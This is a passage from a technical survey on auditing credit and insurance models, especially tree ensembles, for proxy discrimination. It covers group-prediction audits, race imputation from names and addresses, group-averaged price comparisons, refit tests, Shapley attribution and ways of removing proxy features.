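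Sharma therefore compares the threshold with a cautious estimate of each share, the lower end of a confidence interval, and leaves out values with fewer than 30 people. This minimum excluded Laos and Cambodia, whose estimates were above the threshold. The interval allows a 5% chance of error in each region but does not correct for the number of regions. The cautious estimate for the Dominican Republic was 14.5%, just above the 13.7% threshold. Dividing the 5% by 40 to correct for testing 40 countries would lower the estimate to about 11%, and the country would pass.

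The choice of B can matter more than any of this. Sharma used B = 19 in the tests above but B = 3 in a test on California census data. In that test, having no high-school diploma counted as a proxy for "some other race" because the cautious estimate, 29%, was above the 28% threshold. At B = 19 the threshold would have been 72%, and the feature would not have counted as a proxy.

Setting B = 19 can be too lenient. Suppose the lender in the running example adds a column showing whether X₁ and X₂ match, and Group 1 makes up 90% of the people whose answers match. The evidence strength is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the column passes at B = 19, where the threshold is 95%. Yet a model that uses the column can produce an 80-point gap in refusal rates. At B = 3, the threshold is 75% and the column fails.

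Sharma suggests setting the threshold B based on features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and using two values of B to separate low, medium and high risk. This makes decisions consistent, but it also builds past judgements into the threshold. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, which include a way to adjust proxies instead of deleting them.

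### Predicting the group from all the features

Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single features. To find a complex proxy, an analyst can train a classifier to predict the group from all the features at once. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed doing this and measuring the result by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

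BER = ½ [P(guess 0 | Group 1) + P(guess 1 | Group 0)].

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one group is small. If 3% of applicants belong to a group, a classifier that always guesses "non-member" is right 97% of the time. It is wrong about every member and right about every non-member, so its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Balanced accuracy is one minus the balanced error rate.

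Feldman and colleagues connected this measure to the 80% rule, a US guideline for detecting disparate impact in employment. A selection process breaches the rule if the protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other group's. Suppose a model approves a share β of the protected group and only just breaches the rule. It then approves 1.25β of the other group. Anyone could use these decisions to guess who belongs to which group, by guessing that the approved applicants belong to the other group and the rejected ones to the protected group. The balanced error rate of this guess is

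½ [β + (1 − 1.25β)] = ½ − β/8.

A worse breach of the rule makes the guess of group membership more accurate. If no classifier can predict the group with an error rate of ½ − β/8 or lower, no model using the same features can breach the rule while approving a share β of the protected group. For an approval rate of 40%, the error-rate threshold is 45%.

The guarantee becomes very weak when few people are approved. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a model's decisions can have a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 50% and still breach the rule by any margin. For example, a model that approves 0.1% of one group and 1% of the other has an approval ratio of 10%, but guessing the group from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.6%. An audit would have to be extremely precise to rule out such a disparity.

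The balanced error rate is also an average, so even a perfect classifier for the rare value described earlier would have a balanced error rate of 48%. The analyst can check for such cases by applying Sharma's threshold to the leaves of an auditing tree, each of which is a region defined by several features.

### How flexible the auditing model should be

In the running example, the test result depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Half of each group has X₁ = yes, and half has X₂ = yes, so screening features one at a time does not reveal group membership.

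| Test on the running example | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation, mutual information or Cramér's V for X₁ or X₂ | 0 |
| AUC for X₁ or X₂ | 0.5 |
| Highest share of either group at any value of X₁ or X₂ | 50% |
| Logistic regression with X₁ and X₂ | 50% balanced accuracy |
| Tree with two levels of splits | 90% balanced accuracy |

An analyst who used the logistic regression would conclude that the features contain no information about the group. A lender could then train a tree ensemble on the same features and refuse 90% of Group 1. The auditing model should therefore be at least as flexible as the model it checks. If the lender plans to use boosted trees with six levels, the analyst should audit the features with boosted trees at least that deep, trained on the same columns and, if enough records have group labels, on at least as many records.

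Feldman and colleagues observed that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive, but all three classifiers in their experiments would miss this pattern. Two were linear, and the third, naive Bayes, treats features as independent within each group. The researchers also removed unordered categorical features, such as occupation, which would eliminate many proxies before the test began.

Auditing usually requires less data than learning the same pattern from outcomes. In the running example, the group's share is 90% where the answers match and 10% where they differ, while the default rates are 28% and 12%. An analyst would need about 40 times as many borrowers to distinguish the two default rates as to distinguish the two group shares with the same confidence.

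A flexible auditing model can miss a pair of features that the outcome model finds. Suppose X₁ also has its own effect on default in both groups. The lender's tree will therefore split on X₁, and its next split can find the pattern with X₂. Splitting on X₁ alone doesn't improve the auditing tree's predictions, so that tree may never make the split. To reduce this risk, the analyst can train a separate auditing tree for each feature and force it to split on that feature first. With 16 features, this takes 16 trees and covers every pair of yes-or-no features.

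The analyst should score the auditing model on people outside its training data, since a random forest can memorise the groups of people in that data. A low score on a small test set is not good evidence that the features are safe. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) makes this point about pricing audits and recommends three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information.

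For example, an analyst might tolerate a balanced accuracy of up to 55%. If the auditing model scores 53% on 200 people from each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 58%, so the result is "insufficient information". With the same score on 2,000 people from each group, the interval runs from 51.5% to 54.5%, and the features pass.

### Finding the features responsible

Once the auditing model can predict the group, the analyst needs to know which features make this possible. Dropping one feature at a time works poorly when the data contain substitutes, as with gaps between groups. Suppose the lender in the running example also has a postcode feature that predicts the group with 90% accuracy and is unrelated to X₁ and X₂ within each group.

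| Features given to the auditing model | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ and postcode | 90% | 0.97 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 90% | 0.90 |
| X₁ and postcode, or X₂ and postcode | 90% | 0.90 |
| Postcode | 90% | 0.90 |
| X₁ or X₂ | 50% | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy stays at 90% when any one of the three features is dropped, so each looks harmless. AUC is more informative because it reflects the model's confidence, and it falls when a feature is dropped. But it falls by the same amount for all three, so it doesn't show that X₁ and X₂ work as a pair.

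A better method is to keep removing features as long as the accuracy stays the same. Starting from all three, the analyst can remove X₁ and then X₂ without losing accuracy, but removing the postcode reduces it to 50%. The postcode therefore reveals the group on its own. The analyst sets it aside and starts again with X₁ and X₂. Now removing either feature reduces the accuracy to 50%, so the pair is a complex proxy. After the analyst sets aside one of them, the remaining feature reveals nothing about the group.

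With hundreds of features, the analyst can save work by dropping whole sets, such as everything derived from an address. If dropping a set reduces the auditing model's accuracy, the analyst can search within it. Training the model on each set alone also helps, because it reveals sets that are enough to predict group membership even though others could replace them. Both checks miss a complex proxy whose parts are in different sets and which has a substitute elsewhere, so the analyst should repeat the full procedure after setting features aside.

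### Estimating the group from names and addresses

Many analysts have no record of anyone's race. US rules generally prohibit lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain. Lenders and regulators often estimate it instead with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address:

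P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′).

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, P(g | r) is the share of group r who live in area g, and the sum covers all groups. Suppose there are two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname belong to Group 1. If 6 in every 10,000 members of Group 1 live in the person's area, compared with 2 in every 10,000 members of Group 0, the estimated probability that the person belongs to Group 1 rises from 40% to (0.4 × 6) / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2) = 67%.

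The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. This is often false, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) describes another error, which occurs when women take the surname of a husband of another race. The method also requires a table of surnames by race, which few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes using lists of names associated with each group instead.

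Xin and colleagues tested a version of the method that also uses first names. Their data covered 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and they assigned each voter to the most probable group. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But the method correctly labelled only 65% of all Black voters, and it labelled 32% of all Black voters White.

Random errors like these make features look less revealing than they are. Suppose the labels in the running example are right for 80% of each group and the errors are unrelated to X₁ and X₂. The two-level tree still predicts the true group 90% of the time, but it matches only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. An analyst who knew the error rate could calculate the 90% from the 74%.

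The errors are often not random. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on another method of inferring race, cites evidence that BISG often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as White. Income can then look like a stronger proxy for race than it is, because BISG labels many of the richer members of minority groups as White.

The problem is worst for features used to estimate group membership. BISG uses addresses to calculate its labels, which is part of why a postcode will predict them well. Sharma warns that the test fails in this case. To measure how much a postcode reveals about race, an analyst needs labels from another source.

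Imputed labels also distort measurements of the gap between groups. Xin and colleagues compared the average car insurance premiums of Black and White voters, using typical prices for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher with reported race and $3.42 higher with imputed race. Mixing up the groups' members would by itself have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the errors were also related to the racial mix and wealth of each area, and so to prices, which increased the gap by more than the mixing reduced it.

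Predicted group labels can also make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, predicted race from surnames in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The gaps measured with the predicted labels were around 0.02, while the true gaps were above 0.10. With these labels, random forests also appeared to have smaller gaps than single decision trees when they actually had larger ones, so an analyst could have chosen the less fair model.

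### Correcting for errors in the estimates

If an analyst knows the typical errors, they can lower Sharma's threshold to match. Let μ₁ be the average estimated probability for true members of the group and μ₀ the average for everyone else. A region whose true share is T will have an estimated share of

Tμ₁ + (1 − T)μ₀.

If μ₁ is 0.9, μ₀ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.95, the adjusted threshold is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Without the adjustment, a region where 95% of people belong to the group would probably pass. The adjustment assumes that the errors within each group are unrelated to the feature, so it can't be used for a postcode when group membership is estimated with BISG.

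The averages μ₁ and μ₀ have to come from people whose group is known. An analyst who has such a sample can often do better by running the group-prediction audit on it directly. Group labels can come from surveys or from matching customers to public records, such as voter files that include race. The people who respond or match may differ from the rest, so the analyst should check how well they represent the lender's applicants.

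In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues combine a small labelled sample with BISG probabilities for everyone else. They calculate the gap between groups in two ways. The first counts a person with a 70% probability of belonging to a group as 0.7 of a member and 0.3 of a non-member. The second fits a straight line relating the outcome to the probability and uses the slope as the gap.

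The true gap lies between these two estimates if two relationships have the same sign. One is between true membership and the outcome among people with the same probability, and the other is between the probability and the outcome among people in the same group. The analyst can check both in the labelled sample. In tests on voting and COMPAS data, the range between the estimates was up to 5.5 times narrower than the ranges from earlier methods. The proof also works if the outcome is whether a person has a particular feature value, so an analyst could estimate how much more common that value is in one group.

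Other corrections use assumptions instead of a labelled sample. Zhu and colleagues use three inaccurate predictors of the group and infer their error rates from how often they agree, which works if the predictors' errors are independent within each group. The objections to BISG also apply to using surname, postcode and first name as the three predictors.

BIRDiE, a method for correcting gaps estimated with BISG, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share a race, location and other recorded characteristics. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* argues that the corrected gaps would still be biased if women who take the surname of a husband of another race have different outcomes from other women.

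An analyst who can't defend such assumptions can calculate a worst case instead. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam derive the largest gaps in true and false positive rates that are consistent with the measured ones and the predictor's error rates. Their formulas require a fairly accurate predictor, a condition the analyst can check from the available data. The simpler estimates give a single number, but it can be hard to predict whether that number is too high or too low. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that when an analyst assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above a cut-off, the choice of cut-off can determine whether the gap looks too large or too small.

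### Available information and actual use

Even with perfect labels, passing these tests does not guarantee equal treatment. If the features reveal nothing about the group, even in combination, any model that uses only them will approve both groups at the same rate, but its error rates can still differ between the groups. Suppose half of each group has a certain feature value. In Group 0, everyone with the value repays and nobody else does, while in Group 1 the value is unrelated to repayment. A lender that approves only people with this value will approve every repayer in Group 0 but only half of the repayers in Group 1.

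Even when a test shows that the features reveal group membership, the ensemble may not use that information. Weerts and colleagues give the example of face images, from which software can usually predict skin colour, though not every system trained on them uses this to anyone's disadvantage. In the running example, suppose the default rate is 20% in both groups, whatever answers people give. The auditing tree still predicts the group with 90% accuracy, but an accurate model of default gives everyone the same score. An analyst has to test the trained ensemble itself to find out whether it uses the information.

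## Testing whether a trained ensemble uses group information

An analyst can test whether a trained ensemble uses group information by searching its parts for proxies, comparing its predictions with group-averaged ones, refitting a model with the protected attribute, or dividing the gap between groups among the features. These tests can disagree even about the running example. In that example, only group membership affects default. The tree predicts a 28% risk of default for borrowers whose answers match and 12% for the rest, and the lender refuses everyone above 20%.

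### Searching the model for proxy use

Datta and colleagues search for proxy use by measuring each part's association with the group and its influence on the output. Their software writes a decision tree as nested if-then-else statements. Each condition, each subtree and the whole tree counts as a part. The association between a part P and the group A is

1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. Prediction must work in both directions because many harmless features reveal the group in one. A column of 1,000 postcodes may predict race well, but race predicts the exact postcode poorly, so the column has a low association. A condition that sorts those postcodes by racial make-up has a high one.

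To measure influence, the software picks two people at random, gives the first person the second person's value for the part, and checks whether the first person's decision changes. The influence is the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

| Part of the tree in the running example | Association with group | Influence on decision |
|---|---|---|
| Condition "X₁ = yes" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Condition "X₂ = yes" in one branch | 0 | 0.25 |
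| Subtree below "X₁ = yes" | 0 | 0.25 |
| Whole tree | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Only the whole tree qualifies, because the subtree below "X₁ = yes" depends on X₂ alone, and X₂ is "yes" for half of each group. The software measures association across all borrowers, so it does not detect that X₂ predicts the group well among those who reach this subtree. The association would be 0.36 if it were measured only among those borrowers.

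The lender could have learned the same thing from its refusal rates. The search is more useful when a proxy is hidden inside a larger model, as in the masked loan tree described earlier. That tree's approval rates are equal for both races, so the whole tree has an association of 0. But if the areas are fully segregated, the condition on zip code has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5.

Datta and colleagues trained a tree on the 1994 census data without gender. Its first split, on relationship to the householder, was strongly associated with gender and had a large influence on the tree's predictions. In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), they treated marital status as the protected attribute, deleted the relationship column and retrained the tree. The new tree contained a different proxy, which combined age, sex and capital losses. Its association with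 marital status and its influence on the predictions were each about 0.1.

Their results on small datasets are less convincing. They analysed a rule for promoting 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, which had led to a Supreme Court case. The association with minority status was 0.044 for the whole rule, 0.051 for the part covering lieutenants and 0.060 for the part covering captains. In a tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the association with gender was 0.020 for the condition on joblessness and 0.005 for the whole tree. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Joblessness might also be a legitimate reason to refuse credit, and the method leaves that judgement to people.

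Large ensembles are harder to search than the three-tree forest plotted in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. Suppose a forest has 300 trees that all contain the pattern from the running example but differ in their other splits. Replacing one tree's output changes the forest's prediction by at most 16/300 (about 0.05) percentage points, so no single tree affects any decision. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their software can miss many different weak proxies that are influential together. Testing every subset of the trees would find these proxies, but 300 trees have about 10⁹⁰ subsets.

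Whether a test finds proxy use also depends on how the developer writes the model. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. Two of these are that a model has proxy use if the protected attribute is an influential input, and that it has none if its inputs are unrelated to the attribute.

For example, suppose X is a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the group, and Y records whether X matches the group, with "yes" matching Group 1. The group is an influential input to a model that checks whether Y matches the group. But the result always equals X, so a model that outputs X makes the same predictions without using the group. The definition therefore has to depend on the program itself. This means two models with identical predictions can get different verdicts, and a developer can hide a proxy by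 rewriting the model.

### Proxy use in linear regression

Yeom and colleagues developed a faster search for linear regression. They define a part as any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where βᵢ is a feature's weight and αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that term to include. Association is the squared correlation between P and the protected attribute, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's predictions. An optimisation routine looks for the most influential part that has at least a chosen level of association.

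In the running example, a linear regression on X₁ and X₂ gives both features a weight of zero, so it contains no proxy. If the lender adds a column for whether the answers match, that column's term has an association of 0.64 and an influence of 1.

Yeom and colleagues trained a regression to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables. Their protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of black and white residents. The search found a part of the model that combined 58 variables and had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The highest association for a single variable was 0.73. In their approximation of a Chicago police model that scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting, no part with an association of at least 0.05 with race had an influence above 0.03. They recommend thresholds no higher than about 0.05 for both measures, since an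 association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of 0.22.

A tree ensemble is also a sum, with one term for each tree. An analyst could therefore try the same search with trees in place of features. This might find a proxy spread over 300 trees without testing every subset, but it would miss a masked proxy inside a single tree.

### Comparing with a group-averaged prediction

A search for proxy use cannot distinguish flexibility from triangulation. To do this, the analyst also needs outcomes.

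The analyst first trains a group-aware model m(x, a), which estimates the default rate among people with features x in group a. In this notation, the most accurate blind prediction is the mixture described earlier:

blind prediction = Σₐ P(a | x) m(x, a).

The group-averaged prediction replaces P(a | x) with P(a), the group's share of the whole population:

group-averaged prediction = Σₐ P(a) m(x, a).

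The second formula contains no inference from a person's features to their group. With two groups, the difference between the predictions is

[P(1 | x) − P(1)] × [m(x, 1) − m(x, 0)].

It is zero if these features do not change the probability of belonging to Group 1, or if people with these features have the same default rate in both groups. The table shows the comparison for the running example and for the version in which only the answers affect default.

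| What affects default | Answers | Blind prediction | Group-averaged prediction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Match | 28% | 20% | +8 |
| Group only | Differ | 12% | 20% | −8 |
| Matching answers only | Match | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Matching answers only | Differ | 12% | 12% | 0 |

In the original version, each blind prediction differs from the group-averaged one by 8 points, and proxying causes the whole 12.8-point gap in mean predictions. In the other version, proxying causes none of the gap. Both versions have the same blind tree, so no test of the tree alone can distinguish them.

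Pope and Sydnor proposed this approach in 2011 for regression models that set prices or decide eligibility. The analyst includes the protected attribute when estimating the weights, so that the other features don't absorb its effect. When making predictions, the analyst then gives everyone the attribute's average value. In Žliobaitė's invented society, where half the people in the data are immigrants, everyone's predicted income would include half of the 500 penalty. The prediction would be 750 plus 100 per year of education, compared with 602 plus 128 per year in the blind regression. Pope and Sydnor wanted to remove proxy effects while losing less accuracy than banning features such as postcode would.

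Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) defined direct and indirect discrimination mathematically and developed the same idea for insurers in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. They call the group-averaged prediction the "discrimination-free price". An insurer can compute it from any type of model, including a tree ensemble, without measuring how well the features predict the group.

Removing proxying does not necessarily remove the gap between groups. In the earlier example, where expected claims equal one feature and group membership adds nothing, the blind price contains no proxying. Lindholm and colleagues show that it still fails demographic parity and equalized odds. It also fails predictive parity, which requires people with the same price to have the same distribution of claims in every group. They argue that enforcing demographic parity here would stop one insurer from using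 the feature but allow another to use it, only because the two have different customers.

### When the group-averaged comparison goes wrong

The group-aware model needs a record of people's groups. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* reduces this requirement with a neural network that predicts missing group labels while it learns to predict claims. On artificial data, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one when every label was available, and much more accurate when many were missing.

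Even with complete labels, some combinations of features may be rare in one group. In the running example, only 50 borrowers in Group 0 answered "yes" to both questions. If 10% of them defaulted, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 8 points. The estimate of proxying for these answers is also 8 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. For the earlier example of rent records, the comparison is impossible because nobody in Group A has a rent record. The software will still produce a number for someone with a rent record, but that number will be based on data from people with different features.

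Tree ensembles can also fail to use the protected attribute when it is available. Suppose a third of the trees in a group-aware forest split only on X₁ and X₂ because the random draws left out the group. These trees predict 28% for matching answers whichever group the analyst enters. If the other two-thirds use the group correctly, the forest's group-averaged prediction is 22.7% instead of 20%, and the test detects only 5.3 of the 8 points. The analyst can avoid this by training a separate ensemble for each group if both groups are large enough.

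*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) allows the group weights to be either the population shares or another socially justified distribution. Insurers may want different weights because group-averaged prices do not always cover total claims. Suppose 40% of Group 1 borrowers with matching answers default, and 10% of all other borrowers do. The actual default rate is 23.5%, but the group-averaged predictions have a mean of 17.5%. Weights of 90% for Group 1 and 10% for the rest would correct the total but reproduce the blind predictions exactly. Population shares are therefore a safer benchmark for an audit.

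Some researchers prefer another benchmark. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) adjusts the probabilities behind a price until the price is no longer sensitive to the protected attribute. In an example where men were the riskier group, the group-averaged price lay between the prices for men and women. The adjusted price rose towards the price for men as a customer's riskiness increased, and eventually exceeded it. An audit using this benchmark would report a different amount of proxying for the same customers.

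### Refitting with the protected attribute

Regulators have often used a simpler test, in which the analyst fits a regression without the protected attribute, adds the attribute, and checks whether the weights on the other features change. The omitted-variable formula implies that a feature that acted as a proxy for the group will lose the part of its weight that came from doing so. In Žliobaitė's example, adding ethnicity reduces the weight on education by 22%, from 128 to 100.

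Huang and Hooker describe two regulatory uses of this logic. In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission applied it to car insurance claims to find out whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race and neighbourhood income. In 2023, Colorado's Division of Insurance published a draft rule proposing a similar test for life insurance. Insurers would fit both regressions, estimating race from names and addresses where they had no record of it, and compare the weights on non-traditional variables. A shift in a variable's weight would be evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

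In the running example, a linear regression of default on X₁ and X₂ gives both features a weight of zero whether or not it includes the group, so the test detects nothing. If the analyst adds a column for whether the two answers match, that column's weight is 16 percentage points without the group and zero with it. The test therefore depends on the analyst including the right interaction.

The result also depends on what the regression predicts. If the analyst uses the blind tree's predictions as the outcome instead of actual defaults, the matching column explains them perfectly, because every prediction is 12%, plus 16 points for a match. Adding the group then leaves the weight at 16. In general, if a regression on a blind model's own inputs reproduces its output exactly, adding the group will not shift the weights, no matter how much the model relies on proxies. A test for proxying should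 therefore use actual outcomes, such as defaults or claims.

### Coefficient shifts in insurance prices

Huang and Hooker applied a refit test to prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for the same type of driver in 923 zip codes. For each insurer, they regressed price on the area's average claims cost and an indicator for Chicago. They then added an indicator for areas where at least half of residents were not white and checked whether the weight on claims cost changed.

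The usual formula for the standard error of this shift treats the two regressions as independent. But both use the same prices, so most of the sampling variation affects both weights equally and cancels out of the difference. Accounting for this reduced the standard error by an average of 92% and made all 34 shifts statistically significant, when none had been under the usual formula. For one insurer, Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the weight shifted by 12.5%. The standard error of that shift fell from 0.0245 to 0.0021, which raised the test statistic from 1.34 to 15.73.

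Even a trivial shift can be statistically significant in a large sample, so Huang and Hooker also required a relative shift of more than 10%. Sixteen insurers exceeded this threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as a matter of judgement.

The correction matters for anyone who uses this test, but the results do not show that the 16 insurers' models inferred race. The data contained prices but not each insurer's claims, and the regressions left much of the variation in prices unexplained. The shift shows that claims cost and racial make-up explain some of the same variation in prices. An analyst would need claims by group and the insurers' full set of features to find out whether proxying causes this overlap.

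### Why refitting is harder with trees

A tree ensemble has no single weight for a feature. In the running example, changing X₂ from "no" to "yes" raises the blind tree's prediction by 16 points if X₁ is "yes" and lowers it by 16 points if X₁ is "no". The average effect is zero. In the group-aware tree, X₂ has no effect, so the average is also zero. An analyst who compared only the averages would miss that adding the group removed X₂'s effect.

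The analyst would have to compare the effect of X₂ at each value of X₁, or compare the predictions directly. Adding a column also changes which features are available at each split, so effects can shift for reasons unrelated to the group. To estimate how much, the analyst can retrain the ensemble several times with a shuffled copy of the protected attribute, which contains no information. A shift is meaningful only if it is larger than the shifts the shuffled copies produce. The group-averaged comparison avoids most of these problems because it compares predictions rather than feature effects.

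### Dividing the gap among features

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a total among the features that produced it. Here the total is the gap between the groups' mean predictions. Let v(S) be the gap when the model receives people's real values only for the features in set S, with the other values drawn at random from a background dataset. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

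where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. This is the average change in the gap when feature i joins the others, over every order in which the features can join.

The running example has two possible orders. If X₁ joins first, the model still has a random value for X₂, so its mean prediction is 20% in both groups and the gap stays at zero. If X₁ joins second, the gap rises from zero to 12.8 points. X₁ therefore receives the average of the two changes, 6.4 points, and the same calculation gives X₂ 6.4 points. For the 80-point gap in refusal rates, each feature receives 40 points. An analyst should calculate the contributions to both gaps, because a modest gap in predictions can accompany a large gap in decisions.

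Deleting X₁ would remove the whole 12.8-point gap, although its Shapley value is only 6.4 points. Two separate proxies that each added 6.4 points would have the same Shapley values. The analyst can distinguish these cases by calculating the interaction, v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), which is 12.8 points in the running example and would be zero for two separate proxies.

Shapley values also cannot show why a feature contributes to the gap. If the answers alone affected default, the tree would be the same, and each feature would still receive 6.4 points.

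### Correlated features and background data

When features are correlated, the analyst must choose how to fill in the missing values. Suppose the lender's data contain two identical columns recording whether the answers match, and the tree uses only the first. If the software draws missing values from the whole background dataset, the first column receives all 12.8 points and the second receives none. If it draws them only from people who share the known values, each column receives 6.4 points, because knowing either one reveals the other.

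The first method is better for finding out which columns the ensemble uses, because the second describes what information the features contain. However, the first method can create data for people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the ensemble's predictions for them may be meaningless.

The background data can matter just as much. Suppose a model adds 20 points of predicted risk for applicants who rent and have no savings account. In Group 1, 80% of applicants rent, compared with 40% in Group 0. Half of each group has no savings account, regardless of whether they rent. The extra 20 points therefore apply to 40% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 0, creating a 4-point gap between their mean predictions.

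| Background data | Share of gap due to renting | Share of gap due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 points | 0 points |
| Existing customers, all with savings accounts | 2 points | 2 points |
| People who all lack savings accounts | 6 points | −2 points |

The model and applicants are the same in every row. A lender that used existing customers as background data would conclude that savings accounts cause half of the gap, although they are equally common in both groups. Analysts should report their background data and repeat the calculation with at least one alternative. The choice makes no difference in the running example because X₁ and X₂ each have the same distribution in both groups.

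Ordinary importance rankings are a poor way to test whether an ensemble uses group information because they measure how much each feature contributes to accuracy. In the running example, only the split on X₂ reduces impurity, so an impurity-based ranking gives X₁ no importance. Even X₂ could rank far below income or credit score, although X₁ and X₂ together cause an 80-point gap in refusals.

Rankings also understate redundant proxies, because a forest divides the importance among them. Rankings based on shuffling one feature at a time have a similar problem, since the model can still use the other proxies. Shapley values that treat each feature separately also divide the credit, so the analyst should treat interchangeable proxies as one feature when calculating their share of the gap.

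### Explaining a single decision

The tests so far mostly describe averages, but a refused applicant may want to know whether a proxy affected their own case. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a definition based on logic. An explanation is a minimal set of a person's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other values are. An explanation is a factor in proxy discrimination if it does not mention the protected attribute but applies only to real people from one group. The decision is biased if every explanation for it either mentions the protected attribute or is a factor in proxy discrimination.

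One example uses German credit data, with gender as the protected attribute. A model rates an applicant called Yahya as a good risk, and the explanation for the rating consists of his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status. Yahya is single and wants to buy a car. No woman in the data is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men, even though it does not include gender.

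This approach can identify a complex proxy, but only if everyone covered by the explanation belongs to the same group. In the running example, when a borrower who answered "yes" to both questions is refused, the explanation is those two answers. Because 10% of the borrowers who gave them belong to Group 0, the refusal does not count as proxy discrimination. A less strict version could require only that one group's share of the people covered by the explanation reach a threshold. At Sharma's lower threshold of 75%, the refusal would count.

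The result also depends on which people the analyst considers possible. Sonna and Grastien inferred from their dataset that single women do not borrow for cars, but the population may include combinations that are missing from a sample. Finding an explanation for a large ensemble also takes a lot of computation, because the software has to check whether any possible person with the same key values would get a different decision.

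### What each test needs and can establish

If group labels and outcomes are available, the group-averaged comparison is the best first test because it measures proxying directly and does not require the analyst to guess which interaction matters. The other tests can then help locate the features or parts of the model responsible.

| Test | What it needs | Result on the running example | What it can establish |
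|---|---|---|---|
| Search for proxy use | The model's internal structure and group labels | Only the whole tree is a proxy | Which parts are associated with the group and influence decisions |
| Group-averaged comparison | Group labels, outcomes and enough people from each group with similar features | 8 points of proxying in each prediction | How much each prediction depends on inferring the group |
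| Refitting on outcomes | Group labels, outcomes and a regression with the right interactions | No shift for X₁ or X₂, but a matching column falls from 16 points to 0 | Which columns absorb the group's effect in that regression |
| Shapley attribution | The ability to run the model, group labels and background data | 6.4 points for each feature | How much each feature contributes to the gap, but not why |
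| Explanation of one decision | The model and a list of impossible feature combinations | No proxy discrimination, because the group is not certain | Whether the reasons for a decision apply to only one group |

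## Removing or reducing dependence on proxies

A lender whose feature or model has failed a test can delete the feature, alter it, restrict how the trees combine it with others, or change the training so that predictions differ less between groups. Deleting or altering the feature may not narrow the gap in predictions, and the model may still use the proxy after the gap has closed. Before choosing a method, the lender therefore has to decide whether it wants to narrow the gap or stop the model from using the proxy.

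### Removing the feature

Removing the proxy is the usual remedy in lending and the easiest to explain to a regulator. The loss in accuracy depends on how much predictive information the feature adds beyond the other features. In the running example, deleting X₁ and retraining raises the mean squared error from 0.154 to 0.160 and closes an 80-point gap in refusals.

Sharma tested the effect of removing education from a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 in the California census data, where having no high-school diploma had counted as a proxy for "some other race". The AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887, which means that in 1,000 pairs of one high earner and one low earner, the model would rank about 9 more pairs incorrectly.

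If deleting a feature reduces accuracy only slightly, the feature may have contributed little, or other features may have taken over its role, including its role as a proxy. To find out, the lender can repeat the group-prediction audit on the remaining features and compare the gaps between groups in the models with and without the feature. The lender has to delete interchangeable proxies together.

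Removing a complex proxy requires deleting only one of its features. If X₁ also predicts default within both groups and X₂ does not, the lender should delete X₂ and keep X₁.

Deletion can also harm the group it is meant to protect, as it would in the earlier example of the rent records.

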